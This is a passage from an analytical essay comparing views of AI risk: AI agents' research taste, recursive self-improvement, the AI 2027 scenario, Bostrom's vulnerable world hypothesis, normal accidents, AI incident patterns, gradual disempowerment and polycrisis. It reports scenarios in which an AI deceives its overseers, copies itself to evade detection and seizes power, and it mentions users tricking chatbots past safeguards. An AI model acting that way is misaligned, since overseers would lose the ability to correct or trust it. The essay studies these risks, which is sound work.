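Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. Their initial ideas also resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers kept recommending rejection, the agents added caveats to their claims when they should have started again. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

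This design shows where a complete project fails, which a single score would not reveal. Two papers are too few to establish a general failure rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No human researcher attempted the questions in six days, so the study does not compare AI with people under equal conditions. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research. They disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

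The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, also scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human experts. The same model can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at choosing the next experiment but poor at recognising that a whole project needs a new direction.

Other tests had similar results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish, and found that the two matched in broad direction but much less in concrete approach. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a test in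 political economy, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* measure agreement with humans, so an AI with unusual but excellent ideas would score badly on them. Even so, choosing problems looks like AI's weakest research skill at the end of 2026.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

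Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the three-month doubling continues, that it holds for research on thousands of chips, and that the ability to choose problems improves just as fast. The last assumption is the most doubtful, given the other tests.

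They also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself only if research effort grows enough with each point of AI capability, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The threshold is 0.154 per point, or growth of roughly 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated the actual figure at about 0.09, well below that. Adding better experimental taste raises the figure above the threshold for most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

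The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the research humans still do. If people keep part of the work, as Narayanan expects, these figures suggest that even a modest share could prevent a runaway loop, though research could still go several times faster.

### From better research to power over the world

Even if the loop produces AI far better than any human scientist, that AI would still have to overcome physical, legal and political obstacles outside the laboratory.

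Better judgement would reduce physical delays because scientists who choose experiments well need fewer of them. A drug company might test two promising compounds where it would once have tested twenty, although each trial would take just as long. Present systems are also less impressive in biology than in AI research. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best agents met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. That suggests they lacked judgement, which the loop is supposed to improve, though the criteria reward doing what the laboratory did even where another experiment might have been as good.

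Legal obstacles are easier to remove in principle, since a government can shorten an approval process by changing a rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company with superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues call such reasoning technological determinism. The label doesn't quite fit *AI 2027*, in which the Pentagon's purchasing rules slow its use of AI and a president hesitates over nationalising OpenBrain. But the claim about red tape is the least developed part of the argument. Changing a law usually requires agreement among people with opposing interests, and those who want to keep the law could have capable AI advisers too.

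Rivalry between states could more plausibly overcome the usual delays. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and that a country about to come second has an incentive to do something drastic. A government that feared losing such a race might waive its own rules without any AI persuading it. People would then have chosen to remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

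### Harm without wide use

Some harms in *AI 2027* occur before the public can use the system. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, and only a small circle of staff and officials, along with Chinese spies, knows what it can do. The spies steal the model in under two hours by copying about 4 per cent of it from each of 25 servers. OpenBrain's safety team also finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into other computers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it tried.

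These dangers fit the causal chain from development to impact, but the diffusion step involves only a single organisation, because the company that develops the system is also its main user. A forecaster who tracked only adoption by households and firms would miss them. Slow diffusion would still delay other harms, such as job losses across the economy.

The AI Futures Project adds that the usual defences against phishing, such as email filters and good passwords, are designed to stop ordinary criminals. They are of little use against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad. The group therefore treats outside controls as a way to gain time in the early stages and relies on alignment after that.

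Even the worst ending of *AI 2027* involves a physical delay. The United States uses superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, while the AI deceives the people in charge. The AI kills everyone with a biological weapon only once there are enough robots, presumably because until then it needs people to keep its machines running. Slower factories would give people longer to discover the deception. In the less bleak ending, they discover it after bringing in outside researchers and switching to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor. Without that change, extra time would help much less, since people already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one.

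## The view that destructive uses arrive before defences

Slow adoption across the economy gives little protection from a technology that a few hundred people could use to kill millions. A hospital may take years to approve and adopt new software, but a terrorist doesn't need institutional approval. If a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, the forecast depends on its most dangerous users, however few they are, and on whether defences are ready when those users get it.

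### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and notes that a technology cannot be uninvented.

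Bostrom's example of luck is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant telling them why. Nor could governments have confiscated all the world's glass. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity, under constant police surveillance.

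The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
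- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

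Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It has no deadline, so a century without a black ball would not refute it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, discusses a related conjecture of Bostrom's, that people will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues. That conjecture has no deadline either, so anyone forecasting the next twenty years has to estimate separately how soon a dangerous technology will arrive.

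### Four kinds of vulnerability

The danger in the Szilard story, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", is that individuals or small groups become able to cause mass destruction. How serious this is depends on both how easy the destruction is to cause and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

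In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged a surprise attack because neither side expected to be able to destroy all of the other's. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of being attacked first could have started a war that neither side wanted. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create such incentives. In a race to build superintelligence, for instance, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

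In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Each person does slight damage for an everyday reason, such as saving money. The combined damage is devastating and requires no powerful or malicious actor.

The last kind, "surprising strangelets", is an accident that better cooperation would not prevent. An example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the Earth. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could be wrong. American scientists made such an error in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute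 to the reaction.

### How many people would, and how many could

"Easy nukes" would be dangerous even if very few people were willing to use them. If one person in ten million would use a means of mass destruction if they had it, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. If all 800 had access and each killed 1.5 million people, the deaths would reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population. Bostrom thinks the share is plausibly more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people, though he gives no data for this.

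The forecast therefore depends heavily on access. If only a million people have the training and equipment, the expected number of willing attackers among them is 0.1, but if 800 million people have access, it is 80. A tool that gave ordinary people an expert's abilities could greatly increase the danger without making anyone more malicious, which is why people who accept this argument worry about AI. The calculation assumes that people with access are as likely to be murderous as anyone else. This could be wrong in either direction, since laboratories may screen out some dangerous applicants and a determined group can recruit scientists or train its own.

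Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon would be. If it let one person kill a million people, devastation might require over a thousand attackers, but if it let one person kill a billion, two might be enough. Bostrom suggests treating each factor of ten in such a range as about equally likely, and halving the number of willing people covers less than a third of one factor of ten. Restricting access can reduce the risk far more. If only one person in 10,000 can obtain the equipment, the expected number of attackers falls from 800 to 0.08.

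### Aum Shinrikyo: money and motive without skill

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both a motive to cause harm and access to a great deal of scientific knowledge. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Tucker, in *Toxic Terror*, judges that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more. The cult had also tried repeatedly since 1990 to kill people with biological weapons, but caused no known human casualties with them.

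The cult failed despite having ample resources. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its membership at about 50,000, mostly in Russia, and its assets at over $1 billion. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. His account draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that used interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. The head of the programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

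Aum Shinrikyo's members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot easily write down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that working with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", in remarks reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, the next would probably have stopped it. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

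The calculation must therefore also include the share of willing people who could succeed. Information alone would not have turned Aum's scientists into competent weapon-makers. But Aum is a single, very unusual case, and Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult also kept trying after each failure, so a more careful group with the same persistence might do better.

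For AI, the main question is whether a model can replace hands-on experience or only supply information that trained people could already find. The *LabBench* results are only weak evidence that models cannot yet reliably replace that experience, because the test did not measure how much an AI could help an inexperienced person do laboratory work.

### Shocks and the institutions that absorb them

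Bostrom's hypothesis concerns rare, extreme inventions. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, an essay on the blog Cognition Café, Gabe and Shimi (2026) propose a mechanism for new technologies in general. Each technology expands what people can do, and destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. It therefore causes an initial shock, while society does not yet know how to handle the harmful uses. Laws, cultural norms and treaties then absorb the shock and direct the technology towards better uses.

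Gabe and Shimi use nuclear technology as their example of society successfully absorbing a shock. Weapons came first and civilian electricity about a decade later, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. They argue that society has since become worse at absorbing shocks, because technologies now develop faster and institutions have become weaker and more rigid. They blame social media for damaging people's attention and engineered junk food for increasing obesity, and they expect AI to cause human extinction if its development continues as it has.

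The model resembles a queue. If institutions need ten years to absorb a shock and a new one comes every twenty years, society recovers each time. If a new one comes every five years and institutions can handle only one at a time, over twenty years four shocks arrive and institutions absorb two. The backlog keeps growing even if the institutions do not weaken. But institutions can often work in parallel. Road safety engineers, for example, do not have to wait for food regulators to finish. A backlog is more likely when several problems compete for the same scarce resource, such as a legislature's time.

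Gabe and Shimi base their claim about destruction on thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. Breaking a glass takes far less energy than making one. This difference affects recovery, since a city takes much longer to rebuild than to burn, but it doesn't determine how easily people can obtain a weapon. A nuclear bomb is a highly ordered object that took an enormous project to build, and Aum's scientists failed at tasks that were closer to building than to breaking. There is also a political explanation for why nuclear weapons came before nuclear power stations. The American government paid for a bomb during a war, and many of the scientists feared that Germany would get one first. Gabe and Shimi extend the argument to ideologies, saying that destructive ideas spread more easily than deep ones, but the energy needed to break objects has no bearing on how ideas spread. Whether attackers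 or defenders have the advantage varies between technologies, so analysts have to study it case by case, as they do in computer security.

Sandberg's survey of attempts to ban technologies gives mixed evidence on whether institutions have weakened. The US government largely failed to restrict advanced encryption in the 1990s, but in the same decade a United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this the first such advance ban on a weapon of military interest since 1868. Long delays are not new, since the response to smoking also took decades. Sandberg's cases are illustrations and not a systematic sample, so they cannot rule out a decline. A better test would compare response lags for many technologies over a long period, allowing for how fast each technology spread.

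Another possibility is that control fails more often because more technologies are easy to copy, even if institutions are no weaker than before. Sandberg's explanation of why bans succeed suggests this. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Encryption, for example, spread as computer code that easily crossed borders.

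AI could still weaken institutions in future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they depended on human participation, which AI could make unnecessary. If this is right, institutions would have less incentive to protect people just as the shocks grew larger. The argument concerns future incentives and does not measure past decline.

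### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and potentially catastrophic in itself. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas if they had existed before long sea voyages began. But this approach offers no lasting solution if a weapon has no adequate defence.

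General protection would therefore require far stronger powers. To survive "easy nukes", states would have to stop almost every plot. To survive "safe first strike" or "worse global warming", the world would need an authority that could make states cooperate. A disease that one person could use to kill billions might require both powers, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

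Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom deliberately gives the Orwellian name "freedom tag", and AI analyses the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches and can send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

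He raises the main objections to surveillance and world government himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute unusual people, and make everyone else cautious and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold there, people might never be able to try an alternative. Even an unused surveillance system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever next took power could start using it.

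Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for stronger powers, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. He argues against waiting for a clear threat because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. States could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused. Safeguards could require several independent parties to agree before anyone operates it. Bostrom adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse project during a crisis.

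The reply about timing is strong, but it does not show that the safeguards would survive a government determined to remove them. Global governance may also be hard to establish. Bostrom points out that the superpowers failed for decades to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons, although everyone understood the danger. That history supports his view that the world is badly governed, but also suggests that states would not agree to his remedy. He notes that one dominant superpower could in theory impose order without agreement. However, its rivals might go to war to stop it from becoming dominant.

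For the near term, Bostrom suggests more modest measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials and equipment. The Aum case suggests that ordinary policing can also be effective against a large conspiracy. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings during a failed biological attack, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. A lone attacker who needed only an afternoon and household materials would give the police far less to notice. The case for universal surveillance therefore depends on how likely it is that such a weapon is possible.

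## The view that harm comes from organisations and unequal power

A technology can also do serious harm even when nobody intends it and the technology is fairly weak. Several theories attribute this harm to the organisations that run a technology, the pressures on them, and the gap between the people who make decisions about the technology and the people who live with the results. If these theories are right, the same AI system could be harmless in one organisation and dangerous in another.

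### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of this kind after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even though they may be very rare. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word in a different sense.

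Such systems have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that failures in separate parts can combine in ways that designers and operators did not expect. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in either can disturb both.

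The second property, tight coupling, means people have little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short summary of the book on an American patient safety website, explains that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has begun. Many healthcare organisations are complex, but by this definition only hospitals are also tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take an absent colleague's class. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, because engineers can easily understand why it is failing but may be unable to stop it.

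Three Mile Island had both properties. The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel made it look as if the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to. Over half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not worked out what was wrong.

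*Accidents, Normal* reports that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four underlying failures if it had occurred alone, and that three of them had happened before. More safety equipment may not help, because it adds parts that can fail and interact. One of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Better management is also difficult, because a fast-moving failure requires central command, but often only the workers closest to an unusual combination of faults can understand it. Perrow therefore concluded that societies should redesign the most dangerous systems to be simpler, with looser links between their parts, or else shrink or abandon them.

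Other researchers replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to thorough training, learning from experience, and a commitment to safety at every level, an explanation known as high reliability theory. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory and Perrow's on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that Perrow's fitted better. Training was often ineffective, and rival groups within the military protected their own interests instead of learning from mistakes. However, none of these near misses led to an accidental nuclear war, which is roughly what high reliability theory would predict. A good safety record cannot easily refute Perrow's theory, because it also holds that the accidents are rare.

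The theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* excludes the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, because both resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. It attributes such mistakes mainly to incentives. Managers under pressure to produce more cut corners, and investigators blame the operators, which spares the company an expensive redesign. Sometimes the company profits while the public is harmed. One large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it employed fewer inspectors and accepted riskier buildings, which led to more fires.

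A serious failure becomes a catastrophe only with bad luck. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but each lacked another necessary condition, such as a large population nearby. A forecaster who counted only catastrophes would therefore have badly underestimated how often chemical plants failed.

Applying the theory to AI means looking at what a system is connected to and how quickly people can stop it. A mediocre model that trades shares could do much more sudden damage than an excellent one that recommends films if other companies' programs react to its trades within seconds, before anyone understands what is happening.

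### What AI incidents have in common

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies patterns in the harm that AI has already caused. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. CSET researchers had already examined over 200 incidents closely, tracing the events between each system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann grouped the recurring patterns into six mechanisms, then checked these categories against a random sample of 200 incidents, because the first set had not been chosen at random. The first three mechanisms below involve an intention to harm, and the other three do not.

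| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers offer an app for making fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Criminals use a general chatbot to write malicious software |
| Attack on an AI system | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | Faulty face recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person |
| Failure of human oversight | Staff accept a program's implausible results |
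| Integration harm | A scheduling program works as intended but gives café workers unpredictable hours |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether the developer or only the user had intended the harm.

The failures of oversight are the most relevant to the other theories of AI risk, because Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on people to catch a system's mistakes. In one case, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to check whether applicants for British visas had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.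 A more accurate program would have helped, but so would a manager who questioned why the software flagged so many recordings.

Human review is also a weak safeguard if overruling the machine could end the reviewer's career. NarxCare, an American program, scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Its maker says doctors should treat the score as one piece of information. But many states require doctors to consult the program, and in some the police can use its data to help prosecute doctors. Those who fear for their licences follow the score closely, and some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine.

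Integration harm can occur without any error. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and soon sent officers out on about 70 of its alerts a day, which took up time they needed for other work. A 2024 evaluation found that officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls from the public and were less likely to make an arrest.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with the capabilities of models. The study bases this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems, and does not calculate a correlation. These incidents show that weak systems can ruin lives, which is a good reason not to regulate only the most advanced models. But the database does not record how often people use each system without harm, so it can't show that capability makes little difference. Suppose a simple program causes 100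 incidents in a billion uses and an advanced one causes 50 in ten million. The advanced program would appear in the database half as often, even though each use was 50 times as likely to cause an incident.

The database has other limitations that matter for forecasting. It depends on journalists, so it probably contains too many sensational cases of misuse and too few dull cases of integration harm. A rise in its total may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. Some harms, such as the gradual effect on students of relying too much on AI, never take the form of an incident. Past incidents also provide very little evidence about an event that would be the first of its kind, such as a plague that terrorists designed with the help of AI.

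### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm, which leads people to blame a malicious user or a careless engineer. They add a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes the situation that people face, or the situation pushes people to use technology dangerously. Their test for structural risk is whether the danger would remain much the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

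Investigators of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had deliberately switched off its emergency braking system. The crash had at first looked like a failure of computer vision. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to show progress because Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have reduced the risk, but they would have been under the same pressure.

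Technology can also create such pressure while working as intended. According to one interpretation of the First World War, European armies depended on railway timetables so tightly linked that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This left little time to wait, even for leaders who wanted only to defend themselves. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI could have a similar effect by helping states find each other's missiles and submarines, which would create the danger that Bostrom calls "safe first strike". This could raise the risk of nuclear war even if neither side's weapons used AI.

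The boundary between structural risks and accidents is not very sharp. If one Uber engineer had insisted on keeping the brake, the victim would probably have lived. Most disasters involve some mixture of bad intentions, mistakes and bad incentives, and an analyst who looks for incentives will nearly always find some. But incentives help with prediction because, unlike the character of one engineer, they give a reason to expect another company in the same position to take a similar risk. They also explain why a company or country that slows down for safety alone may achieve little, since its competitors may overtake it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore favour shared rules and institutions.

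### Who captures the gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a more productive technology does not automatically make workers better off. Wages tend to rise if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable to employers and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the profits.

If 100 weavers in a workshop make 100 rolls of cloth a day, a machine that lets 50 weavers make the same amount doubles output per worker but gives the owner no reason to hire anyone or pay more. A different machine might let weavers make a finer cloth that sells well, and the owner would then compete with other workshops for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that people choose which kind of technology to develop, and that owners and investors usually make that choice.

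*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two effects that could offset the loss of jobs to AI. Higher productivity could increase demand for the tasks that AI cannot do, and new tasks could appear, just as computers created the need for IT support. If these effects are large enough, demand for workers will not fall permanently. Wages could still drop or unemployment rise for a time, because a person who loses one job may need years to learn another.

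### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors take the argument about bargaining power much further. They think the less visible influence that people have through everyday work and spending matters more than deliberate action such as strikes and boycotts. Firms need people's labour, and people spend their wages on what they want. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it. A customer can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers found it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because the customer also does paid work.

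If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, both sources of influence would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insisted on human oversight of every decision would lose to faster rivals. They add that rules and taxes on employment make people more expensive than lightly regulated AI. Expectations could speed up the process, because a firm that thinks AI will soon do a job has less reason to train someone for it, and a student has less reason to study for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make AI more necessary.

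In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots against anyone.

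Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice their loss of influence and still be unable to stop it, because their influence over the economy, politics and culture would weaken at the same time. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies made rich by AI could spend money to change both policy and public opinion. A state that taxed AI profits would also depend less on its citizens' work, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

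In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this reply inadequate. Jedlička argues that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They extend present trends and assume that people's attitudes will stay much the same. But people act on what they expect. A solvent bank can fail if its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of what AI might do could produce strikes, new political movements or sudden policy changes long before AI could do it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

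This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but it is less clear that opposition would make people safer. Organised workers might win a share of the gains, as Acemoglu and Johnson would hope. A frightened government might equally hand more decisions to AI to control unrest. The objection is also strongest while employers and armies still need people, because a strike has little effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. Opposition may therefore achieve more if it begins early.

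### Harms that make one another worse

Bales's own theory is that several moderate harms from AI could combine into a catastrophe, known as a polycrisis. Bales claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their combined damage will be much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Bales assumes that no single state or company dominates the world at the start, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI seeks unlimited power. These assumptions make the theory compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

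The second claim is the important one, and Bales supports it by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest, as Acemoglu and Johnson also argue, and it can weaken the state. Emergencies use up money and staff. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes may not notice how bad things have become. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

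For example, the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A similar attack during the worst weeks of the Covid pandemic, when hospitals had little spare capacity, would presumably have led to many more deaths. A forecaster who estimated the damage from cyberattacks and from pandemics separately, then added the two, would leave out those extra deaths.

Bales describes three ways the damage could become permanent. A few people or states could gain lasting control, competing institutions could hand most decisions to AI until nobody was in charge, or a weakened society could fail to resist an AI that tried to seize power. The last connects the theory to *AI 2027*, because an AI would not need to be as capable to take over a society already in disorder.

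Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on harmful interactions. Bales acknowledges that other interactions could reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that also prevents other harms. Without an estimate of how strong the two kinds of interaction are, the theory gives a reason to widen the range of a forecast but not to predict disaster.

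### Do transitions hurt the people who live through them?

Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts that AI may resemble earlier technologies but finds this worrying, arguing that the two largest technological changes in history, agriculture and industry, harmed most of the people they immediately affected, although their descendants benefited. By Manheim's estimate, the harm from farming lasted about ten thousand years and the harm from industry about a hundred. Early benefits offer little reassurance, since farming at first brought more food and factories at first brought jobs and cheap goods.

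The evidence on early farmers comes largely from their skeletons. In many places they were shorter than the foragers before them and had worse teeth, which suggests a poorer diet and more disease. But this evidence is ambiguous because many diseases mark the bones only of people who survive them for a while. A damaged skeleton can therefore belong to a fairly strong person, and an undamaged one to somebody who died quickly. Farming also supported far more people. The shift took so many generations that hardly anyone can have experienced it as a transition, whereas AI could change a person's life within a few years.

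Britain's Industrial Revolution is a closer comparison. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew much faster than real wages (wages adjusted for prices). The economic historian Robert Allen calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. In Allen's account, most of the gains went to the owners of capital, and wages began to keep up with output only later. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument would predict this pattern when machines replace workers who have little bargaining power.

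Economic historians still argue about how badly workers fared, partly because the answer depends on how they measure the cost of living. Wages also leave out disease and polluted air, which made industrial towns deadly, especially for children. But Britain's population was growing fast and the country spent much of the period at war with France, so machines were not the only reason wages lagged. One reader of Manheim's essay pointed out that large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times and that children had worked long before there were factories. Judging the harm from industry requires comparing these workers' lives with how they would have lived without it, which nobody can observe.

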